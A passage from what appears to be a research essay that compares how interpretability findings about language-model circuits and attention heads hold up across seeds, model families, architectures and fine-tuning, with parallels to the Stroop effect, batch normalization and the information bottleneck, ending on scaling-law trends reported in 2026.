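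Neither study supports using overlap alone to decide whether two circuits are the same mechanism. In the Pythia models, circuits with an overlap of 0.37 were largely interchangeable. Among the variants, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. The studies used different models and extraction methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but no single cutoff would have sorted these cases correctly.

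Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before extracting circuits. The grouping largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed in both directions. For the other pairs, it did not consistently reveal more structure than splitting the prompts at random.

### Many explanations for one network

We have so far asked whether two circuits share a mechanism as if each had exactly one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

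Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, which gave some 45,500 explanations in total. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each algorithm's steps might occur. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention test, including matches for both algorithms.

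Widening the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, though going beyond four functions didn't noticeably reduce it further. This offers some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same parts.

Suppose explanations X and Y both fit one network, while Y and Z fit another. A researcher who found X in the first and Z in the second would report that the mechanism had changed, even though Y fits both. Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. This is a reasonable defense of the re-test version, as long as X and Y lead to the same checks. It helps the fixed-mechanism version less, because that version depends on there being a fact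 about which mechanism each network has.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2, which suggests that the result isn't peculiar to toy networks. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. After finding a set of connections that could do this with everything else switched off, they searched for another while penalizing any overlap with the first. Both sets chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections out of 2,351. Chen and colleagues went on to find 20 such sets, and one set with only three connections. The search still found good sets when any one of those three was excluded.

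They conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only when others fail. Their own figures make this less clear, because removing either set of connections left the rest of the model at about 46% accuracy, roughly chance for a choice between two names, even though the rest still contained more than 90% of the other set. A set of connections that does the task alone may therefore fail to do it when other parts of the model are active. The experiment shows that more than one circuit can meet the usual criteria, but not that the intact model relies on both.

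### Large parts and small parts

Whether circuits look alike also depends on the size of their components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, across six tasks and five language models. They did this once using whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process every position separately), and once using the individual neurons inside those blocks.

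They measured what share of each example's circuit recurred in at least half the examples. They also compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing another task's circuit.

| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a circuit that recurs across examples (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

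When circuits are described in terms of large components, a model seems to use the same mechanism for every addition problem, but also much the same mechanism for science questions. When they are described in terms of neurons, circuits differ between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 large components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink.

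A high overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that they share a mechanism unless it clearly exceeds the overlap with circuits for unrelated tasks. The extraction method matters at least as much as the task. When Li and Subramani used two methods to extract circuits of heads and blocks for the same task, the average overlap was only 0.23. Circuits for different tasks, extracted with one of those methods, had an overlap of 0.56. If one team studies an old model with one method and another team studies its successor with the other, most of the apparent change could come from the methods.

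### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare two networks without first explaining either. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. This definition avoids the difficulty with X, Y and Z because it compares all possible implementations of each explanation, rather than one description a researcher happened to find.

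In practice, they approximate it as follows.

1. They alter parts of network A that lie outside its circuit. The resulting variant should have the same mechanism as A.
2. They check whether A's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of network B. Representations count as close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other.
3. They do the same starting from B, and repeat both comparisons *n* times.

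The score is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|, where *s* is the number of comparisons, out of 2*n*, in which a network is at least as close to its own variant. If this is true of every comparison, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0. If it is true of half, as it should be when A and B have equivalent mechanisms, *s* is *n* and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. So the score can reflect degrees of similarity. This is useful because whether two circuits count as the same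 mechanism depends on the level of description. For example, two sorting algorithms are alike if we say only that they sort the list, but different if we include how they sort it.

The score also separated GPT-2 models from Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name, which is consistent with earlier studies of their circuits. This result is weaker support because the two families differ in training data and architecture, so their representations might differ even if the models used the same algorithm.

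The method also still requires finding circuits, because its first step depends on knowing which parts of a network lie outside the circuit, and extraction methods disagree about that. For the language models, Sun and Toneva used circuits that other researchers had identified, so errors in those circuits could affect the scores. A more demanding test would use pairs of language models from the same family that independent ablations have shown to solve a task in different ways.

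## How mechanisms vary across seeds, model families, architectures and training

Retraining a network from a different seed is the smallest change compared here, because the architecture, data and training procedure stay the same. If mechanisms outlast behavioral effects, they should at least persist when only the seed changes.

### Retraining the same network

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small transformers in 26 configurations, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 million to 124 million parameters. They trained each of the 24 smaller configurations 50 times and each of the two largest, which have the design of the smallest GPT-2, five times.

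The study compared attention heads by their attention patterns. For each prompt, a head produces a grid of attention weights, with a row for every token and a column for every token it can attend to. A head's stability is calculated in three steps.

1. Take the head's grid and the grid of a head in the same layer of a retrained network, and calculate their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the two grids have the same pattern and 0 if the heads never attend to the same tokens. Average it over 100 prompts.
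2. Do this for every head in that layer of the retrained network and keep the highest average.
3. Average these best matches over all the retrained networks.

For head *i* and *N* networks, the stability is

*S<sub>i</sub>* = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σ<sub>*n*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> *s*(*i*, *j*, *n*)

where *s*(*i*, *j*, *n*) is the average similarity between head *i* and head *j* of retrained network *n*. Because each head can match any head in the layer, the arbitrary numbering of heads makes no difference.

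In a network with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again toward the end. In the 8- and 12-layer networks, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper networks.

The measure may explain part of this pattern. Heads in the first and last layers also resembled their neighbors in the same network, so they could have a good match almost anywhere. Two attention sinks, for example, would score close to 1 even if they used the little attention they have left quite differently. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so one row of every grid agrees automatically, which raises scores more in short prompts. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, although Bali and colleagues attribute this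 to longer prompts allowing more varied patterns.

A head might also appear in a different layer after retraining, as Trott found for previous-token heads. But when Bali and colleagues allowed matches between heads in different layers, the scores rose only slightly and the dip in the middle remained, so relocation explains little of the dip.

The unstable heads seem to matter. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the network became at predicting text. In deeper layers, removing the less stable heads tended to cause more damage. The correlations were small and noisy, and each came from only 8 to 16 heads, so the result is tentative. If it holds up, it would weaken the fixed-mechanism version of the reply to Cronbach, because the heads researchers most need to understand would be the least likely to reappear.

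The dip in the middle layers was not predicted and has no established explanation, but Bali and colleagues did expect a different optimizer setting to help. They had found that layers with larger query weights, which determine what a head looks for, were less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. They reasoned that limiting weight growth should make heads more stable, so they trained a matching set of networks with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that includes weight decay.

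Stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer networks and in all the attention-only networks, but only a little in shallow networks with feed-forward blocks. The networks trained with AdamW predicted text about as well as the others, so comparing their performance could not have revealed this moderator. This is only a modest success for the predicted-variation version, because the prediction came from a correlation rather than from an account of why large weights make heads diverge.

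The residual stream, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, was more similar across seeds than the attention heads were. Bali and colleagues measured its similarity differently, using a method that ignores rotations, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. But the result makes sense if different sets of heads can supply much the same information.

### Larger models in one family

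In an older study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found more stability by looking at what heads do together. They followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the one where a model must work out that John gave something to Mary.

At the end of training, the 160-million-parameter model favors Mary's name over John's in three stages. Some attention heads detect that John has appeared twice. Others use this to steer attention away from John. A last group either copies Mary's name to the output or suppresses John's.

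The heads in these roles changed during training. One head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance held up. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each stage contributed at many points in training and in models up to 2.8 billion parameters. These contributions were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage, and did not change abruptly when heads swapped roles.

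This supports a fixed mechanism at the level of the algorithm, but the test could miss some changes. It checks only whether the three known stages still matter, and with a score of 50%, another process that the researchers weren't looking for could also contribute. The models also differed in ways nobody had predicted. The 160-million-parameter circuit had no duplicate-token heads, which detect a repeated word directly, though the circuits of larger models did. Heads that suppress repeated names helped in Pythia but hurt in the original GPT-2 study, where they suppressed the correct name, so a researcher who knew only the type of head would have wrongly predicted whether it helped or hurt.

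All the Pythia models learned from the same data, which may be why name-copying heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. The largest model in which they found circuits had 2.8 billion parameters, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The networks that Bali and colleagues retrained were less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size.

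### Comparing numbers in three model families

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared models from different developers on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". They chose four Qwen models, one Llama and one Gemma, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and all were at least 98% accurate. For each pair of numbers, they ran the question in both orders and patched attention heads from the run where the answer was yes into the run where it was no. A score of 1 means patching a head fully restored the preference for yes.

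| Model | Highest-scoring head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads in a middle or late layer seemed to produce the answer. When Bhardia and colleagues plotted the models' internal states along the two directions in which they varied most, the yes and no questions were mixed together before the layer with those heads and separate after it. In Llama, the questions had already separated by layer 13, before the top head in layer 15. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, well before the top head in layer 25. The researchers conclude that Llama and Gemma spread the comparison over many components.

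That is convincing for Gemma, where no head stands out, but less so for Llama, whose top head stands out more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's. The plots are also weak evidence that a signal is absent, because they show only two directions and the signal could lie in another. Bhardia and colleagues traced connections between heads only in the Qwen models, so they might have missed a similar structure in Llama.

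All six models were sensitive to the first digit of each number. This is the only feature of the mechanism that the families clearly share, and it follows almost directly from the behavior. Two random four-digit numbers have different first digits 89% of the time, so no model could be 98% accurate without using the first digits.

Nobody predicted the difference between the families, and its cause is still unknown. Llama and Gemma were also the two largest models and the only two the study labels instruction-tuned, so size or fine-tuning could explain the difference.

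Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, suggests that the type of attention may cause another difference between families. Pythia uses ordinary attention, where each head has its own keys, which determine what it finds at each position, and its own values, which determine what it copies from there. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance.

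| Heads removed | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh argues that sharing creates a bottleneck, because damage to one set of keys and values affects every head that uses it. Researchers could identify this kind of moderator from a model's design before training it. But the counts may not be comparable, because seven heads share each set in Qwen2.5-7B, so one removal there may do as much damage as seven in Pythia. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and procedure, and that only matched models trained with and without grouping could isolate the cause.

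The bottleneck's location is another reason for caution, because in both of the larger Qwen2.5 models the crucial heads for choosing names and for recalling facts were in the first layer. Heads there may do something that nearly every task requires, like the large components that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for six tasks. When Bhardia and colleagues patched heads instead of removing them, the important ones in Qwen2.5-7B were in layer 18 and later. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, factual recall depended most on a head in layer 4. Venkatesh measured this shift but does not explain why it happens between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

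### Induction heads and learning from examples

Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text, for example, they make "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads do much more than copy and play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better without changing its weights. Many researchers took them to be the main mechanism behind few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt.

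Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which have also been proposed to explain in-context learning. A function vector is a head's output that represents the task itself, such as giving the opposite after a prompt like "hot: cold, tall: short". Adding it to the model's calculations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. To find the heads that produce function vectors, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples were useless, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

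In a study of 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few attention heads ranked in the top 2% on both induction and function-vector scores, but heads that scored high on one usually scored fairly high on the other. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the best function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the best induction heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

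They give three reasons why earlier researchers reached a different conclusion. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, not how well it learns a task from examples. On that measure, induction heads did matter more in models above 345 million parameters. Earlier ablations also removed heads that did both jobs, and some studies used only small models.

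The comparison with induction heads is somewhat biased toward function-vector heads. Researchers identify function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot tasks and induction heads by their attention to random repeated tokens, so function-vector heads would be expected to matter more for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by testing on different tasks from the ones they used to find the heads. The bias also cannot easily explain why the difference grows with model size.

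Induction heads were very stable, appearing around step 1,000 of 143,000 in every Pythia model, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one, but they haven't tested this by suppressing induction heads during training. The mechanism was therefore much more durable than the account of what it does, and researchers discovered the role of model size only when they compared models of different sizes.

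### Transformers, state-space models and hybrids

Attention lets a transformer use information from every earlier token, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, instead keep a fixed-size memory and update it with each new token. Hybrid models combine the two.

An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer transformer should fail to recall which value went with a given key, as in "A 2, C 3, F 9, C", where the answer is 3. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) found that it does fail. Its training error changed suddenly, which might have been induction heads starting to form, but its accuracy did not improve. A one-layer Mamba solved the task, provided the learning rate was suitable.

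Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, studied how Mamba does this. They trained small two-layer networks of several designs to recall one of 32 pairs. The best transformers gave the right answer a probability of essentially 100%, and the best Mamba about 90%. They then replaced the relevant key in the prompt with a wrong one and restored the original internal state at a single position. In transformers, restoring it at the value (the 3 in the example) brought back the answer, so the network had stored the pairing there. In Mamba, restoring it there had no effect, but restoring it at the final token brought back the answer, which suggested that a single layer had already retrieved it.

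Mamba's short convolution blends each token with the few before it. Arora and colleagues hypothesized that Mamba needs it to link keys with values. When they removed the convolution or narrowed it to one token, Mamba failed almost completely and did not learn the transformer's two-layer method, though it still could have.

On a second task, where keys and values were not always next to each other, Mamba without the convolution did learn the two-layer method. So how removing a component affects the mechanism depends on the task. The researchers predicted that the convolution would matter, but discovered the exception afterwards.

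Mechanisms also don't divide cleanly by architecture. Based, a state-space design, stored the pairing at the value, just as transformers did.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared two language models trained on the same text, Pythia with 160 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many features, each active on only a few inputs. They matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with its own across a million tokens.

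| Compared with the original Pythia features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with a retrained autoencoder | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture added very little to the difference made by a new seed. The largest drop, from a perfect 1 to 0.81, came from retraining the measuring instrument on an unchanged model. But the strongest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, which almost any language model would have to represent. More complex features matched less well, so the averages may overstate how much the two models have in common.

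Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba continues a repeated pattern. Like a transformer, Mamba first combines each token with the one before it and later looks up the combination. It does the first step with a short convolution and usually stores the result one token later than it needs to, for reasons Wang and colleagues do not know. This delay is compatible with the results of Arora and colleagues, who found that the convolution put information about the key at the value itself in only one of their Mamba networks. Transformers and Mamba share a mechanism if we describe it as linking neighboring tokens and then looking up the link, but not if the description includes the parts and positions involved.

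Hybrids allow a more direct test because the same model could use either method. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, gave 12 hybrids and ordinary transformers questions that take two steps. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to identify Alice before it can locate the ball. They copied the internal state at the last token of one story into another story where Alice was somewhere else. The model should output Alice's location from the first story if the state contained the finished answer, and her location from the second if it contained only her name.

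In all 12 models, an attention layer turned the name into a place. In one hybrid, Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of this step on one version of the task, although only four of the model's 28 layers that combine information across tokens use attention. The finding agrees with earlier work that linked retrieval in hybrids to attention.

The exceptions were harder to anticipate. Hybrids often have a few memory-based layers after their last attention layer. When Kale and colleagues swapped two people's locations in the memory of those layers, the odds shifted toward the new location in four of seven hybrids. The swap multiplied the odds of the new location against the original answer by up to 2.7, but this usually wasn't enough to change the model's first choice.

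One of the three negative results is expected from the model's design, because RecurrentGemma's memory can't look something up by key. The other two hybrids have the same kind of memory as models that do retrieve from it. One of the two is Nano-12B. Nvidia removed parts of it and trained what remained to imitate the original, and the resulting model, Nano-9B, does retrieve from its memory. So neither the type of architecture nor the pretraining data determines which models retrieve this way. The other unexplained hybrid has 47 billion parameters, which is unusually many for this kind of research but far fewer than GPT-3 has.

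Function vectors also vary between architectures. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) found that models with similar scores could differ internally. Function vectors came mainly from attention and Mamba layers, but the researchers suspect that Mamba2 learns from examples in some other way. They also found that function vectors mattered more for tasks that draw on knowledge stored in the weights than for tasks about the contents of the prompt, which further limits the account that replaced induction heads.

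### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most chatbots go through several kinds of training after learning to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Any of these could reuse the model's existing circuits, strengthen them or build new ones.

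*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that later training adjusts a circuit built during pretraining. It summarizes several earlier studies. Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects, and Gupta and Gupta (2026) found that models that became better at relying on the prompt mostly reused existing mechanisms.

A 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, also summarized there, is more relevant to the reply to Cronbach. It found that DPO bypassed an ability from pretraining without removing it. The behavior changed while the old mechanism survived, as the fixed-mechanism version predicts. But someone who checked only that the old circuit was intact would have wrongly expected the old behavior.

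*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) suggests that many researchers had found fine-tuning reusing existing mechanisms because they studied tasks the models could already do. On such tasks, fine-tuning mainly enhances what exists, for example by adding a few attention heads. The study examined tasks where fine-tuning improved performance and found that new circuits emerged, with the connections between components changing more than the components themselves. It is not clear how new these mechanisms were, since Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can be largely interchangeable.

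*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. After training, signals along the models' internal connections were stronger and their patterns more varied. *Many Biases, One Circuit* reports that such changes are weaker or inconsistent after DPO. Signals can strengthen without any change in the algorithm, so these measurements cannot show whether reinforcement learning taught the models a new method or made them use an old one more reliably.

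*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than supervised fine-tuning does. One possible reason is the learning rate rather than the rewards. According to the study, GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, relies partly on low learning rates to keep a model from drifting. Small steps would protect existing circuits under any training method, so a fair comparison would need both methods to change the model by the same amount overall.

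The starting model's ability is a more promising moderator because researchers can measure it before fine-tuning. They could sort tasks by how well the model already does them, predict that fine-tuning will create new components only for the tasks it fails, and then fine-tune the model to test that prediction.

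## Effects that outlasted their explanations

According to the reply to Cronbach, explanations last longer than the findings they explain. That could be false even if mechanisms never changed, because researchers might abandon their explanations while the findings survive. Psychology has an old example of this, and induction heads are a much newer one that comes close, since they appear in model after model although researchers have revised their view of what the heads do.

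### Explaining the Stroop effect

In 1935 John Ridley Stroop timed people as they named the ink colors of 100 color words, each printed in a mismatched color, and the colors of 100 solid squares. *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) reports a repetition of the experiment about fifty years later.

| | Conflicting words | Colored squares | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
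| Stroop, 1935 | 110.3 seconds | 63.3 seconds | 74% |
| MacLeod, 1986 | 102.3 seconds | 59.8 seconds | 71% |

The explanations have done much worse. MacLeod reviewed some 400 studies and picked out 18 reliable results that any successful theory must explain. Neither of the two leading theories could explain all 18.

According to the relative-speed theory, the word and the color race toward a single channel that leads to speech. The word usually arrives first, and the competition slows the response. This theory fits 15 of the 18 results, sometimes with extra assumptions, but not the three that test it most directly. If speed decides the race, showing the color before the word should let the color win and interfere with reading. Experiments that did this found no clear reversal. MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar also altered the speeds themselves, by changing the orientation of the words and by giving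 people practice, and the interference did not follow the speeds. Most of the 15 results that fit the theory would also fit almost any theory in which people read the word without meaning to.

The other theory holds that reading is automatic and needs no attention. But adding a second, irrelevant word to the display weakens the interference, which is odd if reading the first word needs no attention. Separating the word from the color also weakens it, and cues about what is coming next can too. MacLeod thought a milder version, in which automaticity comes in degrees, might still work. But psychologists had rarely measured automaticity independently of the interference, and without such a measure they can label whichever process interferes as the more automatic one.

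MacLeod preferred models that process the word and the color in parallel, especially a small neural network that Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland had just published. The network's behavior depends on the strength of each pathway, which grows with practice. MacLeod judged the network compatible with all 18 results, although its designers had simulated only some of them. He noted that new, correct predictions would be more convincing.

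The question was still open thirty years later, when Parris, Hasshim and colleagues (2021) concluded in *The loci of Stroop effects* that existing methods cannot separate conflict between meanings from conflict between responses. They found strong evidence only for an additional "task conflict", in which anything that looks like a word triggers reading. Even "table" or the invented word "fanit" slows color naming more than "xxxxx" does. Part of the difficulty is the choice of baseline. Many researchers compare conflicting words with matching ones, so their results combine the harm from conflict with the help from a match.

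By 1991 there was overwhelming evidence that nearly everyone who can read shows the Stroop effect, but both leading theories of it had serious problems. Psychologists' confidence that the effect was general must have come mainly from repeated experiments. This is a problem for the view that they can generalize the effect only because a theory explains it.

The theories still deserve some credit, because their shared assumption that people can't help reading the word predicts fairly well who shows the effect. First graders show little interference, and people who know only English show less interference from foreign words that resemble English less. But the assumption does not predict that interference peaks around the second or third grade and then declines until about age 60, even though reading improves for much of that time. Parris and colleagues describe experiments with two other results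 it does not predict. Coloring only one letter of the word can eliminate the effect, at least when people respond by pressing buttons, and shrinking the words can reverse it.

### Batch normalization

Machine learning researchers have sometimes invented a lasting technique on the basis of an explanation that did not last. In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization to deal with what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer of a network learns from the outputs of earlier layers, and those outputs keep changing because the earlier layers are learning too. Ioffe and Szegedy believed that this slowed training. Their method steadies a neuron's values by replacing each value *x* with

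γ × (*x* − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values over the current batch of examples, and training sets γ and β. If the values are 2, 4 and 6, for example, the fraction turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

Networks trained faster with batch normalization, and by 2018 most deep learning models used it, though language models now mostly use other kinds of normalization. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation that it works by keeping each layer's inputs stable. After each normalization layer, they added random noise whose mean and variance changed at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the network trained almost as well as a normalized network without the noise.

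The same noise stopped a network without normalization from training at all, which suggests a gap in the argument. In the network with normalization, the next normalization layer could correct much of the shift before it did any harm. So unstable inputs may still hurt a network without normalization.

Santurkar and colleagues' second test avoids this problem. For each layer, they compared the gradient, which determines how training will change the weights, before and after the earlier layers had updated. If batch normalization reduced the shift, the two gradients should have been more alike with it than without it, but they were often less alike. In simplified networks with 25 layers, the gradients barely changed without normalization, but with it they were almost uncorrelated.

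Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization smooths the loss landscape, which is how the error that training tries to reduce varies with the weights. On a smooth landscape, the gradient at one point remains a good guide some distance away, so training can take larger steps. If this explanation is right, other normalizations with the same smoothing effect should work too. The researchers tried several that divide by a different kind of average. These helped about as much, although the layers' inputs shifted more than in an ordinary network, which should have made them fail if covariate shift were the right explanation.

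Other explanations compete with the new one. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the benefit to letting training adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. The old explanation may also be impossible to refute completely because Ioffe and Szegedy never defined internal covariate shift precisely, as *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) points out.

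### The information bottleneck

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed another influential explanation, this one for why networks do well on examples they have never seen. They described two phases of training. In the first, a layer's values come to carry more information about the correct answer. In the second, which is much longer, the values lose information about the input. They argued that the network is discarding irrelevant details, and that this compression allows it to generalize.

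The networks in those experiments used the tanh function, which squeezes each neuron's output into the range from −1 to 1. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in 2018 when they used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. To estimate information, researchers sorted neurons' outputs into bins, which is much like rounding them. To see how the choice of function can affect the result, suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a weight, and we round the output to one decimal place.

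| Input | tanh, weight 1 | tanh, weight 10 | ReLU, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

With a weight of 1, the rounded output shows which of the four inputs the neuron received, so it carries 2 bits of information. With a weight of 10, the tanh neuron's output always rounds to 1.0 and carries no information, although the unrounded outputs still differ. The tanh neuron's measured information therefore falls as training makes the weights larger, while the ReLU neuron's stays at 2 bits. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports more generally that functions that flatten out at both ends produce a compression phase, while linear functions and those that flatten out at only one end do not. It also notes that such estimates do not capture the true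 information in a network whose output is fully determined by its input.

Later results supported the criticism only in part and did not restore the original account. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used better estimates and found compression even in networks whose activation functions do not flatten out. The amount varied greatly with the network's initial weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes networks with arithmetic so coarse that researchers could calculate the information exactly. The first phase appeared with both tanh and ReLU, but larger networks showed no compression. A review, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a demonstration that simple linear networks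 can generalize without compression.

Networks with and without measured compression performed about equally well. Here performance was more invariant than compression, its supposed mechanism, which is the opposite of what premise 3 requires.

When an explanation fails in a new system, either the mechanism has changed or the explanation was always wrong. Researchers can often tell which by testing it again in the kind of system it came from. The covariate-shift explanation of batch normalization failed in ordinary image classifiers, where people were already using the technique, so it was wrong. The relative-speed theory was probably wrong too, because the Stroop effect had hardly changed since 1935. The information bottleneck is harder to classify. The compression measured in tanh networks was repeatable, but if it comes mostly from the tanh function and the rounding, it did not explain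 generalization even in those networks.

### Scaling laws and the break of 2026

Developers of language models have relied for years on a regularity that nobody has explained to general satisfaction. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, showed that a model's loss falls smoothly as its developers use more data, more parameters and more computing power. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. A common form of the law is

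*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*<sup>α</sup>

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation, *E* is a floor that no model can get below, and *A* and α are constants fitted to earlier training runs. One proposed explanation derives α from the number of dimensions along which the data vary. Another holds that models learn many separate skills, starting with those they need most often. Developers could plan a large training run without choosing between them.

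In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of the company's models on a fixed set of its own code held out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

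In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

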